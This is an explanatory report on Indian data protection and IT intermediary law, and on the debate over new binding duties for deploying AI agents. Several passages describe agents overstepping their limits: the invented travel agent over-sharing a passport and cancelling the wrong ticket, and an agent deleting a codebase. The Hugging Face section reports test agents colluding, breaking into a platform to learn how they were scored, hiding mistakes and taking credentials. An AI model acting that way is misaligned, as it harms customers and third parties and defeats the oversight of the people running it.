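# What India's Data Protection and IT Intermediary Rules Imply for Deploying AI Agents

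## The rules in force and what an AI agent does

An AI agent is a software system that uses an AI model to plan a series of steps and carries them out with tools such as databases, email or payment systems. India has no statute about AI agents, so deployers, the organisations that use agents in their own business or offer them to customers, work from laws written for other purposes. The Digital Personal Data Protection (DPDP) Act 2023 and its 2025 Rules cover information about individuals. The Information Technology (IT) Act 2000 and its intermediary rules, amended in February 2026, cover electronic records and the online services that carry other people's content. The Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology (MeitY) has also issued advisories and guidelines on AI, which carry much less legal weight.

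India may eventually pass an AI statute. On 8 October 2026 the IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, said it was time to regulate AI and promised a consultation paper with safety as its priority, according to Business Today's *‘Time has come’* (2026). That was a shift from the previous December, when the government told the Rajya Sabha, Parliament's upper house, that India did not need a single law across sectors at that stage, as EconoTimes' *India Plans Public Consultation on AI Law in Coming Weeks* noted. The minister gave himself a month to publish the paper. By 6 December it was late, and MeitY attributed the delay to developments in advanced AI models, according to Hindustan Times' *MeitY cites developments in advanced AI models as consultation paper delayed* (2026). A consultation paper is several steps short of a bill, so anyone deploying an agent in India this winter has to plan around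 existing law.

### How an agent works

An agent is usually built around a language model, a program that takes in text (and often images and sound) and produces text. The company that trains the model is called the model developer. A model cannot cancel a ticket or send a file by itself, but it can output a request to use a tool, for instance to look up a booking number in a database. Ordinary software around the model runs the request and adds the result to the model's next input. The model can then make another request, and this repeats until the model produces a final answer, the software reaches a limit, or a person stops the process.

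Someone has to supply the agent's instructions as well as its model, connect its tools, and decide what it keeps in memory. The builder writes standing instructions once ("you handle customer service for this company"), and others arrive with each task. Within one task, memory is little more than the running record of requests and results. Many agents also store notes between sessions, so the same instruction can lead to different behaviour in June than in March.

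Permissions are the accounts, passwords and limits that determine which requests the surrounding software will run. If the payment tool rejects any amount above 5,000 rupees, the model can't make a larger payment through that tool. A limit written only in the instructions is less reliable, because the model will usually follow it but sometimes won't.

In *Governing AI Agents*, a working paper for the Indian Institute of Technology Madras, Mohanty (2026) does not define an agent because, he argues, nobody agrees on a definition and the technology keeps changing. He instead describes agents by five characteristics: autonomy, tool use, multi-step action, influence on their surroundings, and adaptability. He draws largely on interviews with fifteen people at eleven organisations, including Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Microsoft and the Indian broker Zerodha. Most of them work for companies that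 build or sell this technology, so they are better sources on how it works than on how often it fails, and the paper gives no failure rates.

One interviewee explained autonomy using the example of a party. If a user says they want to throw one, an agent can infer the occasion, guest list and theme, then send the invitations and order the supplies. The user gives only a goal and the agent infers the rest, so some of the details may be wrong in ways the user would have spotted at once if they had seen them written down.

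A chatbot only produces text, so someone who asks it to draft an email reads the draft before sending it. Nobody has to design this check. An agent with an email tool sends the message itself, so the check disappears unless the deployer deliberately restores it. One way to do so is to require human sign-off, meaning that a person must approve an action before it takes effect. A log records what the agent did, when, with which data and tools, and on whose authority, so that someone can reconstruct events afterwards. Sign-off and logs are both part of the software around the model, so the builder and the deployer can add them or leave them out without changing the model.

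Errors do more damage in longer tasks. An industry leader whom Mohanty interviewed described the damage as the chance of an error times the number of steps. Strictly, this gives the average number of mistakes in a task. If each step has a 1% chance of going wrong, a twenty-step task will contain 0.2 mistakes on average. If the mistakes are also independent, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18%, and it rises to 63% at a hundred steps. Real mistakes are not independent, and agents catch some of their own. But an agent that picks up the wrong booking number at step two can ruin a travel booking even if it performs every later step correctly.

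Some of these actions cannot be undone. One executive told Mohanty about an agent that had deleted a company's entire production codebase. Interviewees also repeatedly worried about access. An agent that can operate a computer as a person does, by looking at the screen, clicking and typing, can see whatever the screen shows and may override permission settings the user chose in a particular app. Several interviewees thought that without access controls, agents would be working in "unbounded territory".

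Interviewees agreed less about how far agents already direct themselves. One insisted that humans still curate the data, design the rules and define the goals, while another maintained that agents were setting goals of their own. The current Indian legal instruments discussed below place duties on people and companies, and those duties do not depend on how autonomous a piece of software is. An agent usually involves several such parties in sequence: a developer trains the model, a vendor writes the instructions and connects the tools, and a deployer grants the permissions and sets the task.

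### The instruments, from statute to guideline

Statutes, which are Acts of Parliament, have the most force. Parliament enacted the DPDP Act on 11 August 2023, and the Press Information Bureau, the government's press office, describes it as a full framework for protecting digital personal data. Its main duties fall on the Data Fiduciary, whoever decides the purpose and means of processing the data. The IT Act is older and broader. The *India AI Regulatory Tracker* (2026), from the law firm AZB & Partners, calls it the principal legislation on electronic communications, electronic records, cybersecurity and the liability of intermediaries. An intermediary is a person or company that receives, stores or transmits an electronic record, or provides a service relating to it, on someone else's behalf. Section 79 conditionally exempts intermediaries from liability for other people's content, an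 exemption known as safe harbour.

India enacted the DPDP Act more than three years ago, but most of its duties are not yet in force. Section 1(2) lets the central government decide when the Act takes effect and set different dates for different sections.

Next are notified rules, which a ministry makes under a statutory power and publishes in the official Gazette. They are legally binding if they stay within that power. The DPDP Rules 2025 fill in the details of the DPDP Act, such as how consent managers register and what security measures to take. The government received 6,915 submissions before finalising these rules. The IT Rules 2021 set out the due diligence that an intermediary must perform to keep its safe harbour.

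The February 2026 amendment to the IT intermediary rules is also in force. The Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology (MeitY) notified it on 10 February, and it took effect ten days later (SCC Online, 2026). It extends due diligence to synthetically generated information, roughly audio or visual material made or altered by computer that looks or sounds real. It also shortens the time platforms have to take down unlawful content. MeitY's *Corrigenda* (2026), dated 26 February, corrected the text, including a reference to the criminal codes, so anyone working from the original notification should check it against the correction.

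MeitY published a draft second amendment on 30 March 2026, revised it on 21 April and took comments until 7 May. Among other things, it would require intermediaries to follow the ministry's advisories as part of their due diligence. The amendment is not binding while it remains a draft, and AZB & Partners still listed it as one on 1 July.

An advisory is a ministry's written instruction or recommendation, not a statute or notified rule. MeitY issued the most important one for AI on 15 March 2024, replacing an advisory from two weeks earlier. MeitY asks intermediaries and platforms to ensure that their use of AI models complies with the IT Act and Rules, to prevent bias and discrimination, and to warn users that the output may be unreliable.

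At the bottom are voluntary guidelines. MeitY's India AI Governance Guidelines of 5 November 2025 contain seven principles and recommendations in six areas of governance, and lean on voluntary measures and technical safeguards. (Mohanty was their lead writer, which is worth knowing when reading his paper on agents.)

Sector regulators have issued both binding rules and voluntary guidance on AI. In February 2025 the Securities and Exchange Board of India amended its regulations to make the firms it supervises responsible to investors for the consequences of AI output they rely on, and those regulations are in force. The Reserve Bank of India's August 2025 report on AI in finance makes 26 non-binding recommendations. In July 2025 the national cybersecurity agency, CERT-In, published voluntary guidelines on keeping an inventory of the components in software and AI systems. AZB & Partners finds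 that these guidelines already influence market practice and what regulators expect in procurement. A supplier can therefore be contractually bound to follow a voluntary guideline if a customer writes it into a tender.

### What applies, and from when

The DPDP Act takes effect in three stages. MYND Integrated Solutions' *G.S.R. 843(E)* (2025), a vendor's copy of the Gazette notification, gives the section numbers. The definitions and the sections setting up the Data Protection Board, which will investigate breaches and impose penalties, took effect on publication in November 2025. Two short provisions on consent managers take effect a year later, and nearly everything else eighteen months after publication. The legal news site Bar and Bench reports that the Rules follow the same timetable, with Rules 1, 2 and 17 to 21 starting at once, Rule 4 after a year, and the core rules on notice and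 data security after eighteen months.

A consent manager is a company through which an individual (a "Data Principal" in the Act) can give, review and withdraw consent to the use of personal data across many services. Registration opened in November 2026, according to an official statement carried in IANS's *Personal data protection* (2026). This changes nothing yet for most deployers of agents. Rijo (2026) points out in *India opens consent manager registration with a ₹2 crore net worth floor* that the provisions letting people deal with companies through a consent manager take effect in May 2027, along with those on consent notices, breach reporting and penalties.

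The government also issued an order in 2026 to remove difficulties in applying the Act. The order clarifies consent for children and persons with disabilities, and the duty to audit data, according to India Briefing's *DPDP Order 2026 Clarifies Consent and Data Audit Requirements in India* (2026).

The position on 6 December 2026 was as follows.

| Date | What starts or applies | Kind of instrument | Source |
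|---|---|---|---|
| 15 March 2024 | Revised MeitY advisory on AI models | Advisory | AZB & Partners |
| 5 November 2025 | India AI Governance Guidelines | Voluntary guideline | AZB & Partners |
| 13 November 2025 | DPDP definitions and the provisions creating the Data Protection Board | Statute and rules, in force | MYND Integrated Solutions; Bar and Bench |
| 20 February 2026 | IT Rules amendment on synthetically generated information | Rules, in force | SCC Online |
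| 13 November 2026 | Registration of consent managers: sections 6(9) and 27(1)(d), Rule 4 | Statute and rules, in force | Rijo |
| 13 May 2027 | Most DPDP duties, individuals' rights and penalties | Statute and rules, not yet in force | MYND Integrated Solutions; Rijo |
| No date | Draft rule on compliance with advisories | Draft, no legal force | AZB & Partners |

Some lawyers put the DPDP dates a day later. The notification is dated 13 November 2025, but its periods run from publication, which the law firm Shardul Amarchand Mangaldas dates to 14 November, giving 14 May 2027. MeitY treated 13 November 2026 as the one-year mark when it opened registration, so 13 May 2027 looks like the better reading, and it is also the safer date to plan for.

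The larger uncertainty is whether the timetable will hold. The Takshashila Institution (2026), a policy research centre, reported that in January 2026 MeitY called in Meta, Google, Apple and others and proposed bringing several provisions forward. They included Rule 15, on transferring personal data abroad, and Rule 23, on government requests for information, which would both have taken effect immediately instead of after eighteen months. Rule 15 matters more to deployers, since an agent that runs on a foreign company's model may send personal data out of the country many times in a single task. The proposal was still awaiting approval when the institution reported it. In mid-November Rijo still gave May 2027 as the start of the main duties.

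Parliament could also change the Act before most of it takes effect. In late October the Digital News Publishers Association, which represents 21 media outlets, challenged it in the Supreme Court. A day later the minister denied that the Act curtails press freedom but said the government was open to amending it (Kumar, 2026, *DPDP Act does not curtail freedom of press*). The dispute is about journalism, not agents, but an amending bill would give others a chance to seek changes too.

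The Data Protection Board of India has no chairperson or members. MeitY invited applications for a chairperson and four members on 6 May 2026 and allowed 30 days. A ministry official said in Hindustan Times' *Six months on, Data Protection Board of India still without chairperson, members* (2026) that the appointments were still not final on 14 November, and no appointment had appeared in the news by 6 December. Companies can apply to register as consent managers through a government portal, but the Board, which decides each application, has no members to do so.

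In August, *India's Data Protection Board* (Chaudhary, 2026) described a growing body of case law that refers litigants to the Board, which it said exists in law but not in fact. Appointing members would not by itself help those litigants much before May, because the only power of inquiry now in force under section 27 covers consent managers that break their registration conditions. The rest of the section and the penalties take effect in the final stage. Someone whose data an agent mishandles this winter has no Board to complain to, and even a fully staffed Board could not yet take up the complaint under the DPDP Act.

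### An invented example

In this invented example, an Indian travel seller offers flights and hotel rooms on its website and uses an AI agent for customer service. A local software vendor built the agent on a model that a foreign developer trained and supplies over the internet. The vendor wrote the standing instructions and connected the tools. The seller gave the agent access to its booking system, its customer files (including passport scans), its email account and a telephone line with a speech generator.

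A storm closes an airport and strands several dozen of the seller's customers. The duty manager gives the agent one instruction, to rebook them and find them rooms for the night. Nobody at the seller reviews the individual steps before they take effect. Over the next hour, the agent rebooks most of the passengers correctly.

For one traveller, the agent finds a hotel room and emails the hotel her entire passport file, though the hotel had asked only for a name and an arrival time and did not need the file. The agent then tries to cancel her old flight but cancels the ticket of another customer with the same surname. That customer's flight is still due to leave, so they have to buy a new seat at a higher price. Finally, the agent calls the traveller, reaches her voicemail and leaves a message about the new booking in a synthetic voice. The voice is not a copy of any real person's, but it is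 lifelike enough that she thinks the caller is a member of staff, and nothing in the message indicates otherwise.

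## The case that existing law is enough

Until mid-2026, the government held that existing law already covered cases like the travel seller's. The seller owes its customers the same duties whether an agent, a new employee or a badly written script cancels the wrong ticket. The fullest statement of this view is MeitY's *India AI Governance Guidelines* (2025). A committee under Balaraman Ravindran, a professor at IIT Madras, wrote them after an earlier draft drew more than 2,500 submissions. It concluded that India did not need a separate AI law "at this stage", given the current assessment of risks. That qualification left room for the government's later change of position.

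### The argument against a general AI law

Most statutes forbid a result or place a duty on a person, whatever tool the person uses. An annex to the Guidelines pairs seven AI harms with statutes that may already cover them. Impersonation by deepfake falls under the criminal code and the IT Act, and misleading advertisements about an AI service fall under the Consumer Protection Act 2019. A hiring tool that discriminates may breach laws on disability, transgender rights, wages or caste. Consumer law also covers deficient service, the obvious complaint for the customer whose flight the agent cancelled. That customer could show that the seller cancelled a valid ticket without mentioning the language model.

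A new statute would also have to define "agent," which Mohanty declined to do in his paper. A definition broad enough to cover every agent might also cover a script that emails payment reminders, and a narrow one might miss next year's products.

The committee would rather have sector regulators govern particular uses of AI than have one law govern the technology. A wrongly refused loan and a misread X-ray have little in common except the software, and the Reserve Bank already has expertise in lending. The committee gives the example of high-speed algorithmic trading, where no person could approve each trade in time, so a general rule requiring human sign-off would be useless. It suggests circuit breakers (automatic stops) instead. The securities regulator's 2025 amendment on AI output is probably the best evidence for this approach, since it did not require a new law from Parliament.

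New rules would also burden a country that mostly uses other people's models. In a foreword to the Guidelines, S. Krishnan, the top civil servant at MeitY, describes computing power, data and models as concentrated in a few global players. India was supporting four startups in the first phase of its programme to build its own models. The committee expects the economic gains to come from wide adoption, and it tells regulators to avoid licences and mandatory approvals unless they are necessary. The committee does not quite spell it out, but duties on model developers would fall largely on foreign companies that India might struggle to reach, while duties on deployers would fall on Indian clinics, lenders and small exporters.

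That burden would depend on what the law required. A licence for every agent could ruin a small travel seller, while a duty to keep a record of the agent's actions might cost very little. The committee does not estimate either cost. Unclear law also costs money, which is presumably why the committee wanted the government to publish a master circular, a single document listing the rules that apply to AI.

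### What the committee asked for instead

The committee wanted regulators to enforce existing law, and companies to make voluntary commitments beyond it, such as codes of practice, technical standards, and published reports on their systems' risks. Companies that sign up might get government certification, technical help, or access to regulatory sandboxes, where they can test products with some legal immunity. Competitors and civil society would watch for violations. The committee suggested that MeitY might publish a compliance schedule within 9 to 12 months, a period that ended in November 2026. It also expected regulators to make some voluntary measures mandatory as the industry matured.

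The Guidelines favour a graded system of liability, in which a party's responsibility depends on what it did, how much risk it anticipated and how much care it took. In the travel example, the seller looks the most exposed because it gave the agent access to its passport scans and let it run without review, while the developer knew nothing about this seller. But the vendor may have known far better than the seller how often such an agent confuses two customers with the same surname. The committee does not explain how to weigh that knowledge against the seller's carelessness, and courts are not required to use its scheme.

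A Reserve Bank committee had recommended leniency in the financial sector towards first-time or one-off errors by AI systems. Ravindran's committee noted this, left enforcement strategy to each regulator, and added that the rule of law was paramount. Even if a regulator waived the seller's penalty, the customer would still have paid for a second ticket.

The committee wants people at "critical decision points" who can review or override an AI system's output before it does harm. It also asks for monitoring and audit trails, especially in critical sectors. One recommendation is to "require" human oversight, particularly for critical infrastructure, but the document is voluntary, so its recommendations aren't binding. The committee also doesn't explain which decisions are critical, though a decision that is trivial for an airline, such as cancelling one ticket, can be important to the passenger.

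The most distinctive part of the Indian approach is what officials call "techno-legal" regulation, which builds legal requirements into software so that breaking them is difficult or impossible. The committee's example is the Data Empowerment and Protection Architecture, a system India first used in finance. Data moves between institutions only with a consent token, a digital record of the individual's permission. The payment tool that rejects anything above 5,000 rupees works on the same principle.

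This suits agents well where a computer can check the rule. Software can easily stop an agent from attaching anything in the passport folder to an email. It is much harder to program "send the hotel only what it needs", because what it needs depends on the hotel and the booking. The committee recognises limits of this kind, warning that privacy technology can reduce a model's performance and that a consent system for training data has only a limited role once the model is in use.

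### The gaps the committee conceded

The case for existing law is weakest on the IT Act, as the Guidelines acknowledge. The Act defines intermediaries broadly, covering telecom companies, search engines and cyber cafes. The committee could not tell how the definition applies to systems that generate data from a user's prompt, or "even autonomously". It asked for an amendment to clarify how the Act classifies AI systems, what their obligations are and who is liable.

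The committee said that the IT Act applied to AI, but it left open whom the Act would protect and who would be liable. The safe harbour in Section 79 protects an intermediary that does not start a transmission, choose its recipient or modify its contents. The committee thought that many AI systems that generate or modify content would fall outside this protection. It also wanted further deliberation on the liability of developers and deployers who fail to observe due diligence under the Act.

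The committee also questioned whether the DPDP Act's principle of tying the use of personal data to a stated purpose is compatible with how modern AI systems operate. Even a technology-neutral law can rest on assumptions about who is able to do what. For example, India restricts prenatal tests to prevent sex-selective abortion, but someone could use an AI model to work out the sex of a foetus from radiology images, so the committee wanted that statute reviewed.

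The committee discussed agents only briefly, writing that their capacity for self-directed action and collaboration "may require us to rethink our current approaches to governance". Its action plan puts an analysis of legal gaps and "clear liability regimes" in the short term, amendments in the medium term and new laws in the long term. The committee also proposed a national database of AI incidents, to which companies could report without fear of penalties, because India lacked evidence about the harm AI was causing. This slightly weakens its main conclusion that the current risks did not justify a law, because it reached that conclusion before anyone had built the system that would measure them.

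Ministers sounded more confident than the committee. Jitin Prasada, a junior IT minister, told the Rajya Sabha on 19 December 2025 that the Guidelines did not allow unrestricted deployment of high-risk AI, according to the Press Information Bureau's *India AI Governance Guidelines do not allow unrestricted deployment* (2025). He also said that the Guidelines created no independent audits, appeals or new oversight bodies. Any restriction therefore has to come from a statute or a sector regulator. The committee had not settled what counts as high-risk and had only recommended that India develop a way of classifying risks.

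### From the January draft to a promised law

MeitY published the first draft in January 2025. The subcommittee that wrote it did not intend it to create law directly. The subcommittee raised many questions about copyright, competition and data without clear answers, according to The Secretariat's *MeitY's AI Regulation Report*. It also proposed a permanent committee to coordinate AI policy across ministries, the news site Storyboard18 reported. Comments were due by 27 January, but the consultation closed on 27 February, according to the government portal IndiaAI.

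Observers disagreed about how strict the draft was. *India's AI Governance Guidelines Report* (Sridhar, 2025) suggested that several recommendations might depart from the "looser" approach people had come to expect, if the government carried them out. BOOM's *MeitY Unveils India's AI Governance Guidelines* later described the same draft as promoting self-regulation. The draft consists largely of open questions, so it can support both readings.

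The news report *India's new AI governance guidelines push hands-off approach* (2025) described the November text as a "significantly changed revision" that took a hands-off approach. The text kept the permanent coordinating body, now called the AI Governance Group. The drafters adopted the seven principles after the January draft, taking them from the Reserve Bank committee's report of August 2025. One principle, "Innovation over Restraint", favours responsible innovation over caution when all else is equal. The government was still promoting this principle in February 2026, when the Press Information Bureau's *India AI Governance Guidelines* (2026) listed it among the key takeaways.

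Officials began to change their position in June. The IT minister, Vaishnaw, told the news agency PTI that the current IT law long predated AI's rapid emergence and that India might need a new framework, according to The Pioneer's *Time has come for separate AI law, says IT Secretary* (2026). On 3 July Krishnan, who had written the foreword to the Guidelines eight months earlier, went further, saying that existing law had so far coped with initial concerns such as deepfakes, but "probably the time has come to look at a separate legislation". He would not say when a law might appear.

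On 23 October Vaishnaw said that the risks of AI had crossed a threshold that called for a law, according to Hindustan Times' *Govt to issue consultation paper on a new AI law* (2026). EconoTimes pointed out that he did not say what had changed his mind. The incidents of mid-2026 in which AI agents broke into outside computer systems may have hardened the government's view, but Vaishnaw and Krishnan were already talking about a new law by the start of July, and none of these statements cites the incidents as the reason.

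A new law would probably keep much of the old approach. Vaishnaw still maintained that a law alone could not regulate AI and that India needed techno-legal solutions (Aryan, *India to release AI regulation consultation paper within 30 days, says Vaishnaw*, 2026). He also expected industry to take primary responsibility for addressing the risks (IANS, *Govt coming out with paper on AI regulations next month*, 2026). EconoTimes reported that he called for human oversight across AI systems and their uses, but he set out no draft duties for the sectors he named.

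The consultation paper's delay, which MeitY blamed on advanced AI models, gives the old position some support. If new models can delay a consultation paper, they could also make a statute outdated soon after Parliament passes it. This is a better argument against writing technical thresholds into law than against a simple duty to keep records.

### What "existing law applies" settles for a deployer

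Using an AI agent does not exempt anyone from existing law. Under the Guidelines, developers and deployers should comply with all Indian laws, show regulators on request that they have done so, and give people a way to report harm. The travel seller should therefore assume that its ordinary duties to customers continue while the agent is working, and should not wait for an AI statute before deciding who may cancel a ticket.

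It settles much less about an agent's mistakes. None of the seven harms in the annex involves an agent taking a wrong action that nobody intended. Most concern illegal content, training data or biased decisions. The closest entry, on algorithmic trading, is about using AI to distort the market. Intention also matters for some of the criminal offences the committee lists. Cheating, for instance, requires dishonesty or fraud, so a court would have to find that someone at the seller, the vendor or the developer acted dishonestly or fraudulently. If everyone involved was merely careless, that offence is unlikely to help the victim.

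Courts would also have to decide how much care is enough. The seller might check a sample of the agent's actions every week, approve each cancellation by hand, or rely on the vendor's tests. The committee would reward due diligence, but it does not explain which of these would count. A judge could decide this from the facts, as judges do with other kinds of carelessness. Over time these decisions would guide deployers, though the first few would learn the standard by being sued.

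Enforcement is another weak point, and the committee itself wrote that existing laws work only if enforcement is predictable and timely. In December 2025 the government named the DPDP Act as one of the laws it was relying on, but most of that Act is not yet in force for the traveller whose passport file went to the hotel.

The alternative to a general law was to fix the gaps one at a time, and the government's record on this is mixed. MeitY notified binding rules on synthetic media about three months after the committee published the Guidelines. Progress has been much slower on copyright, which the committee left to a separate government panel. That panel finished its first working paper in December 2025 and promised a second within two months, but had still not prepared it in October 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *Centre's AI and copyright committee falls silent, second paper overdue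 by months* (2026). MeitY can change its own rules by notification, but Parliament would have to pass the committee's proposed amendment to the IT Act's categories.

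## The case for new binding duties on AI agents

People who want new binding duties on AI agents start from cases like the cancelled ticket, where the harm comes from what the agent did. Once its main duties take effect, the DPDP Act will cover the passport file that the travel seller's agent emailed to the hotel, and the amended IT Rules deal with lifelike synthetic voices. Neither has much to do with the cancelled ticket. The agent handled that customer's data, but the customer's loss was a seat on a plane, and nobody had posted or hosted anything unlawful.

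### How a harmful act can fall between the statutes

Rajat Sethi and Deborshi Barat of the law firm S&R Associates make the legal argument in an article for the legal directory Chambers. They say the IT Act and the DPDP Act are aimed at intermediaries and data rather than the behaviour of autonomous systems. The Reserve Bank and the securities regulator have rules on outsourcing, resilience and audits, but the lawyers think these rules assume that an identifiable person is ultimately in control. That assumption is weak when a user sets only the goal, and weaker when the agent delegates part of the job to other agents.

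A victim who relies on general law has to prove things that an agent makes hard to prove. According to the lawyers Sethi and Barat, liability under the Consumer Protection Act depends on an identifiable defect, negligence requires foreseeable harm, and crimes typically require a guilty state of mind. If an agent wrongly cancels a ticket, the seller can reply that it never told the agent to do so, the vendor that its instructions were sound, and the developer that it didn't know of the seller or the vendor. If each is partly right, perhaps none of them had enough control to take the full blame, which Sethi and Barat call a "responsibility gap".

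The customer with the cancelled ticket has more recourse than this suggests, because they can still complain of deficient service. Sethi and Barat accept that older doctrines may narrow the gap. A court could treat the agent's acts as within the authority its user gave it, or hold a company responsible much as it would for an employee's work. Foreseeability may also be less of an obstacle than they suggest. Nobody could have predicted that exact cancellation, but a deployer could easily foresee an agent confusing two customers with the same surname, and every published incident makes it harder to claim that it could not have anticipated such mistakes.

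The gap is wider for third parties. Suppose the agent, searching for rooms during the storm, had placed holds on forty rooms at a small hotel and let them lapse at midnight. The hotel would probably have no contract to sue on and would have to prove that someone was careless. Even if it won, it might struggle to collect, because insurers increasingly want to exclude or restrict AI losses under companies' existing liability policies, according to reports cited by Sethi and Barat.

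The better argument for new duties is that a lawsuit comes after the harm and needs a claimant with enough at stake to bring it. If an agent overcharges ten thousand people by forty rupees each, hardly any of them will sue, and many will never notice. A duty to test the agent or report the error would apply even if nobody complained.

### What the advocates ask for

Sethi and Barat suggest putting such duties in the proposed Digital India Act, a possible successor to the IT Act. It could sort AI systems by risk, require designs that let others audit and trace decisions, and make companies test high-risk systems before deployment and monitor them afterwards. The lawyers also say the India AI Governance Guidelines don't deal adequately with mandatory incident reporting. They think the risk in fields such as healthcare and finance could justify strict liability, under which a victim need not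 prove carelessness. They consider negligence law, contracts and insurance sufficient for low-risk uses.

Pattanaik (2026) argues in *From Guidelines to Law* that binding duties should apply to the state too. A widow in Hyderabad lost her family's subsidised rice because Samagra Vedika, a computer system run by the state of Telangana, had wrongly matched her late husband, a rickshaw puller, with a car owner of a similar name. Officials accepted the match, and Pattanaik writes that no law required any of them to check it. Thousands of other families also lost their rations. Samagra Vedika was not an agent, and officials still decided whether to act on its matches. An agent with permission to edit the ration list would remove that human review.

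Pattanaik wants an Act of Parliament that borrows the European Union's risk-based design and holds government to the same standard as business. Most of India's current AI rules come from one ministry, MeitY, which can easily issue and withdraw them. In March 2024 it told companies to get permission before releasing "unreliable" models, then dropped the requirement about two weeks later, after the industry objected. Most of the duties in the data protection Act have yet to start, although Pattanaik describes it as already operating. This delay strengthens the case for doing more.

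In March 2026, Parliament's committee on communications and information technology recommended that the government explore a comprehensive law to prevent the misuse of AI, according to the law firm Khaitan & Co (2026). "Misuse" suggests a person with bad intentions, so a law based on that recommendation might not cover an agent that causes harm by mistake during a legitimate task. The consultation paper that the minister promised in October could have the same gap. IANS reported that it would concentrate on safety, deepfakes and skills, with no mention of agents or liability.

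Individual members of Parliament have worked on other issues. *Notes from the Asia-Pacific region* (Nadkarni, 2026) lists three private members' bills from the summer session, all about children's safety online. Nadkarni expects none of them to be taken up.

In a separate paper on self-regulation, based on interviews with more than a dozen experts, Mohanty reports that civil society organisations doubt that voluntary measures work. He defines self-regulation as creating no enforceable obligations, so a company that broke its own code would risk its reputation or its membership of an industry body, but no legal penalty. He still found general agreement across government, industry and civil society that India needed some self-regulation. They disagreed over high-risk uses, for which some of the people he consulted insisted on binding rules.

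### The Hugging Face break-in and the call for a regulator

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for cybersecurity skills broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The evaluation group METR found in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026) that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board and about 700 had joined the attack. They seem mainly to have been trying to learn how the test was scored. The episode is relevant to an argument about acts that no person intended because nobody had told the agents to attack anyone.

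By September the break-in had become part of the Indian debate over binding rules. Business Standard's *AI agents raise safety concerns* (2026) reported that the industry saw it as AI models crossing a red line. It also reported six more cases, disclosed by OpenAI that month, in which models had hidden mistakes, acquired credentials without authorisation, or communicated between environments that were supposed to be isolated. The government maintained that there was no reason to slow India's AI efforts.

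Srinivas Padmanabhuni, chief technology officer of the company AiEnsured and a specialist in AI testing, told the newspaper that India needed "an independent regulator with actual teeth". He would let industry bodies write common benchmarks and standards for red-teaming, which means deliberately trying to make a system fail. But an industry body cannot compel a member to run a test or publish the result, so in his view it ends up as a place to coordinate. His regulator could demand tests, investigate incidents, order fixes, and delay the release of an unsafe system. These powers would apply to high-risk uses and to frontier AI, the most capable models, while lower-risk applications stayed under voluntary standards. (Mandatory testing would presumably be good for his line of work, though that does not make him wrong.)

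The power to delay a release is the boldest part of this proposal and fits the Hugging Face case least well. The agents escaped during a test, so a regulator that controlled only the release date would have acted too late. Powers to investigate and order fixes, and rules on how developers isolate the systems they are testing, would have been more useful. But an Indian regulator would have had trouble using any of these against an American company testing in its own environment. The incident is better evidence that agents can do serious harm unprompted than that a particular Indian rule would have prevented it.

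India has no body with the powers Padmanabhuni describes. According to Khaitan & Co., the inter-ministerial group set up in April 2026 is to look for regulatory gaps, assess whether the law needs amending and issue guidelines. The telecom regulator once proposed an Artificial Intelligence and Data Authority of India. In evidence printed in the Standing Committee on Communications and Information Technology's *Impact of Emergence of Artificial Intelligence and Related Issues* (2026), MeitY described that body's job as overseeing how data is digitised, shared and sold.

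The government's budget for this work is small. The same report puts the five-year budget of the IndiaAI Mission, the national AI programme, at ₹10,371.92 crore, of which "Safe & Trusted AI" gets ₹20.46 crore (about 205 million rupees), or 0.2%. Before setting up its AI Safety Institute, MeitY also told the committee that there were "no accepted conformity standards, evaluation systems, or risk management frameworks" for AI. This is a problem for supporters of both binding duties and voluntary commitments, because regulators need an agreed standard to enforce and companies need one to follow.

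The Data Security Council of India, an industry body, drew a milder lesson from the summer's events. Its guide to liability for agents, published on 30 October, applies established legal doctrines to systems with several vendors and proposes no new standards. Rediff's *DSCI Releases India-Focused AI Liability Guide For Agentic AI* (2026) called the guide timely because of the July escape. The council describes it as a discussion paper and is inviting comments from industry, so no court has to follow it.

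### Binding rules for deployment only

Chetan Mangalwedhe, who runs the company TalentiFi-X, would keep rules voluntary for AI models but make them binding for deployment, especially in hiring, credit, insurance and public services. He told Business Standard that India was "overwhelmingly a deployer of others' models, not a frontier trainer". He argues that a blanket AI law would therefore burden start-ups and global capability centres, the Indian offices that do technical and back-office work for multinationals. He would change his view if an Indian laboratory began training frontier models, or if a deployed system caused systemic harm in India.

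A lender in Pune has an address, a licence and customers who can complain, so the authorities can enforce a rule against it without help from California. The lender also decides what the agent may do, which often matters more than the model. Padmanabhuni wants testing because foreign models bring risks of bias, and he points out that the tests would have to reflect Indian languages, regional accents, caste, religion and income. The lender could run many of these tests without seeing inside the model.

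A list of sectors is a rough guide to risk, though. Travel is not on Mangalwedhe's list, so the seller's agent would remain under voluntary rules even though it can access passport scans and cancel tickets. A bank's agent that only gives branch opening hours might face the full duties. Rules based on permissions, such as whether an agent can move money, cancel a contract or disclose identity documents, would match the risk more closely. They would also be harder to draft and easier to evade, for instance by splitting one agent into three.

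Deployment rules also do not address the developer's share of the problem. If a model has a fault that appears once in a hundred thousand tasks, no single lender is likely to find it, but the developer might. A deployer could ask for information about such faults in its contract, and Sethi and Barat recommend audit rights and indemnities (promises to cover the other side's losses). A large bank may get these terms, but a travel seller with twelve employees will probably have to accept the developer's standard contract.

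### Cost, foreign developers and outdated rules

Layered rules partly answer the objection about start-ups, because a small company with a low-risk agent would have few duties. But a start-up that screens job applicants would still have to pay for tests that a large competitor can more easily afford. Public testing would help. If a hundred lenders use the same foreign model, one published assessment of how it handles Marathi or caste-linked surnames costs less than a hundred private ones. Mangalwedhe and Padmanabhuni disagree about how far binding rules should reach, but both want India to be able to test AI systems independently.

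Binding duties would be harder to enforce against foreign developers. MeitY's Krishnan acknowledged in July that many providers of virtual private networks, which route internet traffic through remote servers, serve India from abroad without registering there (Kumar, 2026, *Govt weighs new AI law as evolving technology raises fresh concerns*). A model developer could do the same. But Krishnan also mentioned three Chinese apps that people had misused to shut down battery-operated vehicles remotely, which the government had asked Google and Apple to remove from their stores. India can sometimes put pressure on a distributor when it cannot reach the maker. Cutting off a model that thousands of Indian businesses depend on would be far more disruptive than removing three apps, so a threat to do it might not be credible.

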